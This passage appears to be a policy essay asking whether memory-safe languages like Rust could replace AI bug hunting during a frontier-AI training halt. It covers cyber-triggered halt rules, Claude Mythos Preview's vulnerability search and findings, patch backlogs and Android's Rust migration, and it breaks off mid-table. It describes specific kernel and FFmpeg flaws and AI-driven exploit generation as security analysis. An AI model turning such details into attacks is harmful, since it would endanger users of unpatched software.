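# Memory-safe languages and secure-by-design engineering as substitutes for AI bug hunting during a training halt

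## What a training halt would take from defenders, and what prevention offers instead

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something the program should not allow, such as reading another user's messages or taking over the machine. Programmers add new ones whenever they write code, and many go unnoticed for years. Human specialists used to find them with the help of automated testing tools, but AI models can now do much of this work. In AI bug hunting, a model reads the source code, identifies possible flaws, runs the program to check them, and writes a report for the program's maintainers. The best-known model used for this is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

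*Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls the ability to find software flaws inherently dual-use, since a model that can spot a weakness for an attacker can also spot it for a defender who wants to patch it first. Some people therefore want a training halt, a coordinated stop to training more capable frontier models, once those models become too good at hacking. A halt would keep the next model from both attackers and defenders, and the flaws it would have found for defenders would stay in the code.

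Ordinary engineering might make up for some of that loss, and the main candidate is the memory-safe language, of which Rust is the leading example for low-level software. Such languages stop programmers from making one large class of mistakes, so nobody has to hunt for the resulting bugs. The idea predates the worry about AI and has official backing. The US cybersecurity agency CISA and the National Security Agency have published a joint guide, *Memory Safe Languages*, on how organisations can overcome obstacles to adoption. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends that policymakers fund the search for flaws in open-source software and also push for software that has fewer of them.

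### Halts with a cyber trigger

The clearest trigger of this kind is a company's own rule. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking skill. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if, with no human help, it can find zero-days (vulnerabilities the software's maker does not know about) and build working attacks on them across many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. Once a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards strict enough for such a model.

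The rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in a coming model, Astra, and that it was pausing any internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls. Agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models meant for release, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. That run restarted on 28 August. By 1 September, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had concluded that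 Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough to release it. The trigger may be changed or dropped, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company is rewriting the framework.

None of the three announcements estimates what defenders would lose in a halt. The one from 18 August mentions "great cost and delays", but to OpenAI's own research. The framework's table of thresholds includes contributing to better cyberdefence tools among OpenAI's duties at the High level, but lists only the halt at the Critical level. *Path to Astra* comes closest to addressing the subject, warning that the extra safety checks can slow or stop legitimate defensive work. The Frontier Model Forum rightly tells firms to weigh the benefits their models give defenders, but doing so requires some idea of what else could provide the same protection.

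Halts agreed between states would mostly be triggered by something other than a model's hacking skill. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of arithmetic operations anyone may use to train a model. *Article IV* of another draft treaty would let an international body pause a training run that shows "worrisome" capabilities, without singling out cyber. A cyber trigger would fit easily enough into such a treaty, since *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, repeats a list of capabilities that experts link to loss of human control, and the list includes offensive cyber. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, the product of a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists,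 does address cyber directly, saying that no AI system should be able to carry out on its own a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or equivalent harm. This one-sentence rule makes no exception for defensive use.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, discusses the losses from a halt more directly, though in general terms. Broad restrictions mean forgoing benefits, so most proposals envisage an end to them. Finke considers progress in "preparedness", which includes society's resilience to stronger cyberattacks, as one condition for loosening a limit. Safer software could therefore replace some of the lost bug hunting and also bring the end of the halt closer.

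In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason to slow down, but his proposal would let training continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and he expects well-directed AI systems to be among the best tools for defence against careless or malicious ones. Anthropic sells such systems, but the argument does not depend on who makes it. If AI is that good at defence, a halt would take a lot from defenders unless something else can provide a fair part of the same protection.

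### Two variants of a halt

The size of the loss depends first on whether the halt touches models that already exist.

**Variant (a), the training-only halt**, stops the training of more capable models and leaves existing ones in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is an example, because it would preserve access to current AI applications. Defenders could still point today's models at code that nobody has examined, run them for longer and build better tools around them. They would miss only the flaws that later models would have found and that today's models can't find at an affordable price.

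That increment could still be large. OpenAI tested Astra on 20 recent high-severity vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. OpenAI reports that Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, while generating far less text, and that it also found two unknown vulnerabilities. The test mainly measured exploitation of known flaws, so it is only indirect evidence about finding new ones to repair. But a real treaty would probably freeze defenders less completely than the variant's name suggests. Finke notes that under a cap on computing power, developers could still improve models with better data and better algorithms.

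**Variant (b), the halt on use**, also restricts the strongest existing models, so defenders lose some of the bug hunting they already have. A bill before the US Congress, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would create the legal means for such a halt. According to the sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill mentions the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and lists falling back on an earlier version of the system among its measures. Astra's release resembled a mild form of variant (b), in that OpenAI planned to open the model's most advanced hacking abilities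 to a small group of testers first and to a wider circle of defenders later.

Under variant (a), attackers also go without the next model, so they are less likely to find the flaws that remain in the code. Under variant (b), much depends on who complies. A company that makes hospital software loses its bug-hunting model when the provider switches it off, but a criminal group with its own copy of a capable model can keep using it. Variant (b) is therefore worse for defenders than a count of lost bug reports would suggest, at least where capable models have already spread beyond the reach of the halt.

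### Memory-safety errors, and how Rust stops them

A program keeps its data in memory, which is a long row of numbered bytes. A program is memory-safe if it reads and writes only memory it is entitled to use, and only while it is entitled to use it. C, the language of most operating-system kernels, leaves both conditions to the programmer. Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) dates the first report of memory-safety vulnerabilities to 1972 and describes memory-safety errors as still one of the leading causes of vulnerabilities in code written in memory-unsafe languages.

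A buffer overflow is an error of place. This C function copies a name out of a message that has arrived over a network:

```c
void read_name(const char *packet, int length) {
    char name[16];
    for (int i = 0; i < length; i++)
        name[i] = packet[i];
}
```

The array `name` has room for 16 bytes, numbered 0 to 15. If the sender controls `length` and sets it to 40, the loop runs past the end of the array and writes byte 16, byte 17 and so on into adjacent memory. That memory often includes the return address, which is where the program continues when the function ends. Because the sender also chose the contents of the message, they can choose the new address and so control what the program does next.

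The same loop in Rust looks almost identical:

```rust
fn read_name(packet: &[u8], length: usize) {
    let mut name = [0u8; 16];
    for i in 0..length {
        name[i] = packet[i];
    }
}
```

The difference is that the compiler adds a bounds check to `name[i]`, comparing `i` with the array's length, 16, before each access unless it can prove that the index is always in range. When `i` reaches 16, the check fails and the program stops with an error instead of writing. `packet` carries its own length too, so the program cannot read past the end of the message either. The programmer's mistake is still there, and an attacker can use it to crash the program, which is a nuisance and sometimes a serious one, but can no longer use it to take control.

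Use after free is an error of time:

```c
char *msg = malloc(32);
strcpy(msg, "hello");
free(msg);
puts(msg);
```

The first line allocates 32 bytes of memory and stores their address in `msg`. The third line frees the bytes, but `msg` still holds the old address, and the fourth line prints whatever is there now. This mistake is easy to spot in four lines, but in a browser the release and the later use may be in different files written by different people, and the program may have reused the same 32 bytes for another task in between. If an attacker can fill those bytes, the program will treat the attacker's data as its own. A bounds check doesn't prevent this, because the address is still valid even though the memory there is now used for something else.

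Rust deals with this before the program ever runs, through a rule called ownership. Every value has exactly one owner, normally a variable, and Rust frees the memory when the owner goes away. Passing a value like this one on to another function moves the ownership, and the old name becomes unusable:

```rust
let msg = String::from("hello");
drop(msg);
println!("{}", msg);   // the compiler rejects this line
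```

The function `drop` takes ownership of the text and frees it. The last line uses a value that `msg` no longer owns, so the program does not compile.

Ownership alone would be too strict for practical work, because many parts of a program need to look at the same data. Rust therefore allows borrowing: code can hold a reference to a value that it does not own. Two rules keep this safe. A reference may not outlive the value it refers to. And at any one time a value may have either any number of references that only read it, or a single reference that can change it. The second rule sounds fussy until one meets a case like this:

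```rust
let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
let first = &v[0];
v.push(4);             // the compiler rejects this line
println!("{}", first);
```

The list `v` may not have room for a fourth number. The program would then copy the list to a larger block of memory and free the old block, leaving `first` pointing into freed memory. Using `first` after that would be a use after free, even though nobody wrote `free` in the code. Rust rejects the `push` because it changes the list while `first` is still borrowing from it.

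Java and Go reach the same end with a garbage collector, a background process that frees memory only when nothing refers to it any more. Garbage collection slows programs and uses extra memory, which is one reason developers kept writing kernels and browser engines in C and C++ for so long. Rust's ownership checks lengthen compilation and try programmers' patience, but they don't slow the running program. Rust also allows code marked "unsafe", in which the programmer takes back responsibility for some of the rules.

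### Stock and inflow

Rust can protect only code written in Rust, and an enormous amount of C and C++ is already running. Google sees no realistic way to make C++ rigorously memory-safe and is considering a gradual move to other languages. It also thinks it must improve the C++ it already has, using a safer subset of the language and hardware features that catch bad memory accesses as they happen.

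So there are two quantities to keep apart: the stock of vulnerabilities in deployed code, and the inflow of new ones each year. A simple model connects them. Let *a* be the inflow per year, *S* the stock, and *L* the mean lifetime, the average number of years before someone finds and fixes a vulnerability or removes the code around it. If every vulnerability has the same chance of disappearing in any given year, *S*/*L* of them go each year, and the stock changes at the rate

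d*S*/d*t* = *a* − *S*/*L*.

The stock settles where the two terms are equal, at *S* = *a* × *L*. With an inflow of 100 a year and a mean lifetime of five years (both figures invented for illustration), the stock is 500.

Prevention lowers *a* and hunting lowers *L*. Suppose prevention cuts the inflow by 80 per cent overnight, or better hunting cuts the mean lifetime from five years to one. Either change eventually brings the stock down to 100, but one takes much longer than the other.

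| Change, starting from a stock of 500 | After 1 year | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Prevention: inflow falls from 100 to 20 a year | 427 | 247 | 100 |
| Hunting: mean lifetime falls from 5 years to 1 | 247 | 103 | 100 |
| Both | 197 | 23 | 20 |

Prevention takes five years to achieve the reduction that hunting achieves in one, because better new code does not remove old flaws any faster. Even if no new flaws were added, half the original stock would remain after about three and a half years. Hunting works faster but has to continue indefinitely. If variant (b) took away the hunters' models once the stock had reached 100, and the mean lifetime of a flaw returned to five years, the stock would rise to about 353 within another five years. Prevention and hunting are only partial substitutes, and they work best together because the long-run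 stock equals the number of new flaws added each year multiplied by their mean lifetime in years.

The model overstates the effect of both bug hunting and prevention. Easy flaws go first, so the last part of any stock shrinks more slowly than the formula implies. A bug report also shortens a vulnerability's life only when somebody writes the fix and users install it, and IAPS warns that automated attacks will exploit years of backlog in writing and installing fixes. Programmers also can't cut the inflow of new flaws by 80 per cent overnight. Some kinds of prevention avoid part of the delay because they act on existing code, either by rewriting it in Rust or by hardening it (changing the compiler, libraries or hardware so that its flaws are harder to exploit).

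### Three questions for every method

How much a method of prevention is worth to defenders during a halt depends on three things.

1. **Which flaws does it remove?** Rust's rules stop buffer overflows and uses after free. They have nothing to say about a program that forgets to ask for a password. A bug-hunting model can look for both.
2. **How fast does it work?** A pause of a few weeks, like OpenAI's in August 2026, is over before a change of programming language could affect anything. In a halt of several years the answer turns on how quickly new code displaces old, and on whether the method can reach the old code at all.
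3. **Does it need AI models that a halt would freeze or deny?** A team that chooses Rust for a new component needs no AI. A team that wants to translate a million lines of old C may depend on it heavily. Under variant (a) that team could carry on with today's models, at today's level of skill; under variant (b) it might have to stop.

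## What AI bug hunting finds: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it generally, because it did not yet have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partners, mostly makers of widely used software, so they could fix their code before others had a similar model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, describes how a small team at Anthropic used the model to search open-source software for zero-days.

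### The search procedure

For each program, the team sets up a container, a sealed-off environment without internet access, and puts the source code and a running copy of the program inside it. The model first ranks the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they are to hold an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while a file that reads raw data from the internet or handles logins might get a 5. Separate copies of the model then start on the highest-ranked files, one file each, which makes it less likely that hundreds of copies will report the same bug.

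Each copy of the model gets a paragraph of instructions that amounts to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." It reads the code, guesses where a flaw might be, and runs the program to test the guess, adding debugging code if needed. It then reports either that it found nothing or that it found a bug, with steps to reproduce the bug and a working demonstration. A final copy reads the report and judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This filters out bugs that are technically valid but would affect one user in a million.

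The team had used the same set-up with earlier models, and nothing in it depends on Mythos Preview. Defenders could therefore keep using the method during a training halt, but the model they run it with would stop improving.

### Two old flaws

The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues describe was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver can acknowledge the pieces that arrived and leave gaps for those that did not. OpenBSD's kernel keeps a list of these gaps. Each new acknowledgement can delete gaps from the list or add one at the end.

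The code checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible, but it did not check the start. The numbers wrap around to zero after about four billion, so a start far outside the plausible range could satisfy two comparisons that should never both be true. The kernel would then delete the only gap in the list and try to attach a new one to the entry it had just deleted. That crashes the machine, and an attacker could trigger it remotely and repeatedly. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

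Rust might not have helped much here. It has no ordinary null pointers, and its compiler makes the programmer decide what happens when a list entry is missing. A careful programmer would have handled the empty list properly, but a careless one would have told the program to stop. That would have crashed the kernel, which is all an attacker could do with the original bug.

The second flaw is stronger evidence for prevention. It is in FFmpeg, a library that decodes video for nearly every major service that handles it. FFmpeg's H.264 decoder processes each frame in slices and keeps a table of which slice owns which part of the picture. The table's entries only go up to 65,535, and FFmpeg uses that number to mean "no slice here". The slice counter has no such limit, so in a frame with enough slices, a real slice gets the reserved number. The decoder then treats empty padding as a neighbouring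 piece of the picture and writes outside its memory. Rust's bounds check would have caught that write and stopped the decoder.

The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite of the surrounding code in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. FFmpeg's developers and outside researchers tested the library heavily by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes), but they missed the flaw for sixteen years. Mythos Preview found it, along with several more important ones, in several hundred runs over FFmpeg that cost roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues think this flaw would be hard to turn into a working attack.

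Besides these examples and another in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language, the team reported thousands more vulnerabilities that the model had rated high or critical. By April, professional reviewers had checked 198 of the reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89 per cent of cases and were within one level of it in 98 per cent.

The agreement has held up as the sample has grown. On its public disclosure dashboard, Anthropic (2026) reports 88.0 per cent exact agreement across 1,868 findings by 2 November. Agreement was lower for the 302 findings that Claude models called critical. The outside firms agreed on only 170 of these, or 56 per cent, and moved most of the others down to high. The sample also leaves out findings that Anthropic has no plans to report. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, says reviewers had assessed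 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and found that 90.6 per cent were real but only 62.4 per cent were really high or critical. About 620 is therefore a better estimate than 890 of how many in a thousand unreviewed findings with those ratings would really be that serious.

### How many of the flaws are memory errors

Most of the bugs that Carlini and colleagues discuss are memory-safety errors. If that mix were typical, languages like Rust could stand in for most of what the model does. The team gives four reasons for the mix:

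1. Operating systems, browsers and other critical programs use C and C++, which allow such errors.
2. Experts have audited these programs so often that the remaining bugs are hard to find, which makes them a good test of a model.
3. Memory errors are easy to verify.
4. The team has long experience with them.

Only the first reason is about the software that defenders have to protect. Easy verification and staff expertise are selection effects, because they shaped what the team looked for and could confirm, whatever else was in the code. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops a program when it touches memory it shouldn't, so a bug report that triggers it is almost certainly genuine. When the team sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all turned out to be real. No such tool exists for a missing permission check, because somebody first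 has to know who was supposed to have permission. The second reason is partly a selection effect too, since the team wanted a hard test and chose its targets accordingly.

The dashboard allows a rough check because Anthropic labels each published flaw with its bug class. On 2 November the dashboard listed 95 public records in CVE, the standard catalogue of known vulnerabilities. By label, 65 (68 per cent) are out-of-bounds accesses or uses after free. Another 27 are clearly something else, such as login bypasses, database injections and failures to check a certificate, and three are hard to place.

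The 27 flaws that aren't memory errors are also more serious on average. Anthropic lists 19 of them as high or critical, against 31 of the 65 memory errors, so more than a third of the serious flaws in the list are not memory errors. The proportion of memory errors varies a lot between programs. All seven records for Wireshark, a tool that decodes network traffic, are memory errors, but only six of the 13 are for wolfSSL, a C cryptography library that billions of devices use. One of the other seven wolfSSL flaws would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a bank's website is genuine, and a perfect translation of wolfSSL into Rust could have kept the mistake.

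Even 68 per cent is probably too high for software in general. The 95 records are a small part of what Anthropic has reported, and the same selection effects shaped them. The limited evidence from actual attacks also suggests a lower figure. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critique by a security company, traced 442 CVE records to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. One is a database injection in Ghost, a publishing platform written mainly in JavaScript, a memory-safe language. According to The Next Web, Google discovered that a criminal group held a zero-day found with AI, and that flaw was a logic error.

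Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) also examines AI-found flaws across the whole industry. The main result, according to Mascellino's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026), is that 50 per cent of the flaws that Google thinks AI probably found would let an attacker remotely run code on the victim's machine, compared with 26 per cent of other flaws. Google also rated 58 per cent of the likely AI-found flaws as medium risk and 39 per cent as low risk, compared with 28 and 69 per cent of the others.

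Google says AI-found bugs look more severe than those people find largely because researchers point their AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning everything. It also warns that public records undercount AI discoveries. The 50 per cent figure does not measure memory errors, because attackers can also run code on someone else's machine in other ways. Memory safety would not have prevented Google's example of an AI-found flaw that attackers later exploited, a command injection in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that let outsiders run commands without logging in.

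### The repair bottleneck

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. When Carlini and colleagues published in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1 per cent of the potential vulnerabilities that the model had found. The search was only weeks old, and some of the delay was deliberate, because human reviewers checked the most severe findings before Anthropic passed them on, to avoid overwhelming maintainers.

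The May figures below for reports and fixes come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list that recorded what the dashboard showed at its launch.

| Open-source findings, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
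| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch has doubled, but the number that maintainers knew about and had not patched rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Maintainers patched roughly 100 a month over this period. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports. At least 28,000 other candidate flaws had neither gone through outside review nor reached a maintainer.

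These figures are rough. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total for reports excludes many duplicates that earlier totals included. Anthropic may also miss fixes that some maintainers make quietly. The 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings that Anthropic calls true positives include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix.

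VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, 15 more than in September, while total findings had risen by nearly 12,000. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's critique with the dashboard and concluded that part of it is right and part rests on a misreading. The dashboard's total of 629 is the better count of fixes. VulnCheck also takes the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people are finding the same bugs first. The jump isn't evidence of this, because Anthropic marks a ledger entry as a duplicate when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings.

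Two shortages cause the delay. The first is a shortage of reviewers. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) names human validation as the bottleneck. The service sends reports that no human has checked to projects that opt in, so their maintainers have to check them instead. By early November, according to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had published 34 reports from the service, rejected 19 of them and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

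The second shortage is of maintainers, many of them volunteers. In the spring, some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch.

Companies that repair their own code fix vulnerabilities much faster. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product that ran on the less capable Claude Opus 4.7, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in the product's first three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched from Anthropic's reports by November. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't see what partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products, so the public totals miss a large part of what the programme achieves.

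A pause of a year or two in finding new flaws would do less harm to open-source software than the raw number of findings suggests, because maintainers already have more reports than they can handle. It would still do some harm, since a better model might find a few flaws that matter more than everything already in the queue. Losing access to current models would also take away help with checking reports and drafting patches. By preventing flaws, memory-safe code spares maintainers the work of reviewing and patching them, a benefit that a count of prevented bugs leaves out.

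### Whether earlier models would have found the same flaws

The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is the best available guide to how much defenders would lose by going without the next model, but people disagree about how large it is. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, flatly denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

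Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence by a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting known flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. High and critical vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations rose after the launch, to 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

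AISLE, a security start-up, claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's finds. The maintainers of curl had already used several AI scanners on its code before Mythos Preview examined it. Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than the earlier tools.

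I don't put much weight on AISLE's result, because recognising a flaw that someone has already found is far easier than searching a large program for it.

Curl is a stronger case, but it is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Firefox is evidence for the opposite conclusion. The 271 fixes in version 150 were more than ten times the number of bugs Mozilla had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6, though Anthropic does not say whether Mozilla put the same effort into both searches.

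An internal test at Anthropic comes closer to a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects and graded the crashes on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 caused between 150 and 175 crashes of the mildest grade and about 100 of the next. Mythos Preview caused 595 across those two grades, a little over twice as many. It also took full control of ten programs, which Opus 4.6 never did. A run of the newer model may cost more, and the test mixes finding bugs with exploiting them, but the number of crashes roughly doubled while successful exploitation rose far more, which fits Epoch's reading well.

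Epoch thinks defenders gain mainly from fewer false alarms and better judgements of severity. These save human reviewers' time, which is the scarcest resource. So a training halt might hurt defenders less by leaving flaws undiscovered than by making them spend more hours sorting good reports from bad ones. Memory errors would be least affected, because AddressSanitizer can confirm them whichever model finds them. The halt would mainly affect work on logic flaws, which Rust doesn't help prevent.

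### Whether AI favours defenders in the long run

Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to eventually help defenders more than attackers. They cite fuzzing as a precedent. When the first large-scale fuzzers appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers are now a basic tool of defence. The team concedes that attackers could have the advantage in the short term, but expects defenders to use their resources more efficiently and to fix bugs before new code ships. deSouza (2026), writing for Google Cloud in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, makes much the same forecast, including a dangerous transition period.

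The part about new code is convincing. A developer can run a model on a program before anyone outside has seen it. A flaw fixed then never reaches users, and attackers have no public patch to study. AI bug hunting can therefore reduce the number of new flaws in released software, as a memory-safe language does.

Old code is hard to secure because attackers can learn from every published fix where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview can turn a public vulnerability notice and the matching code change into a working attack with no human help, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. This exposes anyone who has not yet installed the fix.

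Google's figures for 2026 fit this worry. Monthly disclosures of vulnerabilities doubled from 5,045 in January to more than 10,000 in July and August. Attackers exploited 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch. Google suggests that attackers may be using AI to analyse patches, but it has not shown that AI caused the rise. Eight bad months don't refute the forecast, because it allows for a bad transition. The forecast also has no date, so it is hard to see what evidence could refute it.

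Results from curl suggest that defenders can run out of flaws to fix, at least in a small and carefully maintained program. But results from Firefox suggest that one model can find relatively few flaws in a program and the next can still find hundreds. Defenders who have fixed the flaws that today's models find are therefore safe only until attackers get a better model.

This weakens Anthropic's argument as an objection to a training halt. If attackers are also limited to today's models, defenders gain time to work through the backlog before newer models can find more flaws. The argument is stronger against a halt on use, which would take the models away from maintainers who still have thousands of known flaws to patch, while leaving some criminals with access.

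## Android's move to Rust, 2019 to 2025

Android, Google's phone operating system, provides the longest public record of what an organisation gains by preventing memory errors. Around 2019, the Android team began writing new code in memory-safe languages while leaving most of its old C and C++ in place. Over the next five years, the yearly number of memory-safety vulnerabilities fell by more than 80%.

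Google credits most of the improvement to the change of language, but some of it came from bug hunting, which a training halt could weaken.

### New code in Rust, old code left alone

Much of Android is written in Java and Kotlin, which are memory-safe, but for years the parts that decode video, run the radios or communicate with the hardware were in C or C++. The Android Open Source Project has put C, C++ and assembly at over 70 per cent of the platform.

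The Android team planned to move new development to memory-safe languages over time rather than rewrite all its existing code (Google, 2022). In Android 13, about 21 per cent of new native code (C, C++ and Rust together) was in Rust. Android then had about 1.5 million lines of Rust, including open-source dependencies, in components that Google would otherwise have written in C++, such as the key store, the ultra-wideband radio software and the framework for virtual machines. Nobody had yet found a memory-safety vulnerability in the Rust code, though Google did not expect that to last.

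Rust then caught up with C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) compares the net lines (additions minus deletions) of Rust and C++ that Google's own developers contributed. C++ was far ahead until 2022, and the two were about level in 2024. In the first three quarters of 2025, six years into the move, Rust was slightly ahead, but Google was still adding almost as much C++.

### The count and the share

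Google counted 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android in 2019 and 85 in 2022. The number rose slightly in 2023, when the number of reports of all kinds was unusually high. By September 2024 Google had counted 27 that year and projected a full-year total of 36. The Hacker News (2025) gives the 2024 total only as under 50. The figures come from Android's security bulletins, which according to ThreatDown include critical and high-severity flaws from Google's reward programme for outside researchers, as well as flaws reported internally.

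Google more often quotes the share of all Android vulnerabilities that are memory errors. That share was 76 per cent in 2019 and 24 per cent in 2024, and it fell below 20 per cent for the first time in 2025.

Most of the drop in memory errors' share of flaws reflects a real fall in their count, but the share slightly exaggerates the improvement because other flaws became more common. If the 223 memory errors in 2019 were 76 per cent of all flaws and the 36 in 2024 were 24 per cent, other flaws rose from about 70 to about 114. Had they stayed at 70, memory errors would have made up 34 per cent of the 2024 total.

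The number of memory errors in 2025 is less clear, because Vander Stoep's text gives only their share of all flaws. If the number of other flaws held at 114, a share below 20 per cent means fewer than about 28 memory errors. If the number of other flaws doubled, the same share would allow up to about 57, which is more than in 2024. The 2025 figure shows that memory errors became a smaller share of flaws, but it doesn't establish that their number kept falling.

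### Why old code gets safer

Memory errors fell substantially even though most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages. Google's explanation is that vulnerabilities in existing code become less common as the code ages.

If every vulnerability is equally likely to disappear in any given year, as in the model of stock and inflow, and the mean lifetime is *L* years, the fraction of a batch still there after *t* years is exp(−*t*/*L*). The density, meaning the number of vulnerabilities per line, then falls with the age of the code in the same way:

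density at age *t* = density when new × exp(−*t*/*L*).

New code therefore has exp(5/*L*) times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. Google puts this ratio at 3.4 using lifetimes from an academic study and at 7.4 using lifetimes it observed in Android and Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Solving for *L* gives

*L* = 5 / ln 3.4 ≈ 4.1 years, and *L* = 5 / ln 7.4 ≈ 2.5 years.

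Google calculated both ratios from the lifetimes, so they are not independent evidence that old code is safer. For independent evidence, Google cites its 2021 finding that Android's memory-safety bugs were mainly in recently changed code.

The academic study is Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*. They took 5,914 catalogued vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C or C++ and used each project's version history to estimate how long the flaws had been there. They checked the method against 1,171 vulnerabilities whose origin people had already traced. An exponential curve fitted the lifetimes well, both overall and for individual projects, but the mean varied a lot from one project to another:

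| Code | Mean lifetime | Time for half the flaws to go | Density of new code compared with five-year-old code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | about 2 years | 1.4 years | 12 times |
| Android and Chromium (implied by Google's ratio) | 2.5 years | 1.7 years | 7.4 times |
| Average project (implied by Google's ratio) | 4.1 years | 2.8 years | 3.4 times |
| OpenSSL, an encryption library (Alexopoulos and colleagues) | about 7 years | 4.9 years | 2 times |

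Google also ran a simulation with numbers like Android's. In it, the code base doubles every six years, vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, and new development shifts to memory-safe languages over ten years. By the end, memory-safety vulnerabilities have dropped sharply even though there is more memory-unsafe code than at the start, because so little of that code is new.

### Android improved faster than the formula predicts

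The formula also allows a check missing from Google's post. If the number of flaws found each year is proportional to the number still in the code, the annual count should fall from 223 in 2019 at a predictable rate once new errors become rarer.

| Assumption about new memory errors after 2019 | Expected count in 2024, *L* = 2.5 | Expected count in 2024, *L* = 4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| They stop completely at once | 30 | 66 |
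| They fall steadily to half the old rate by 2024 | 160 | 176 |

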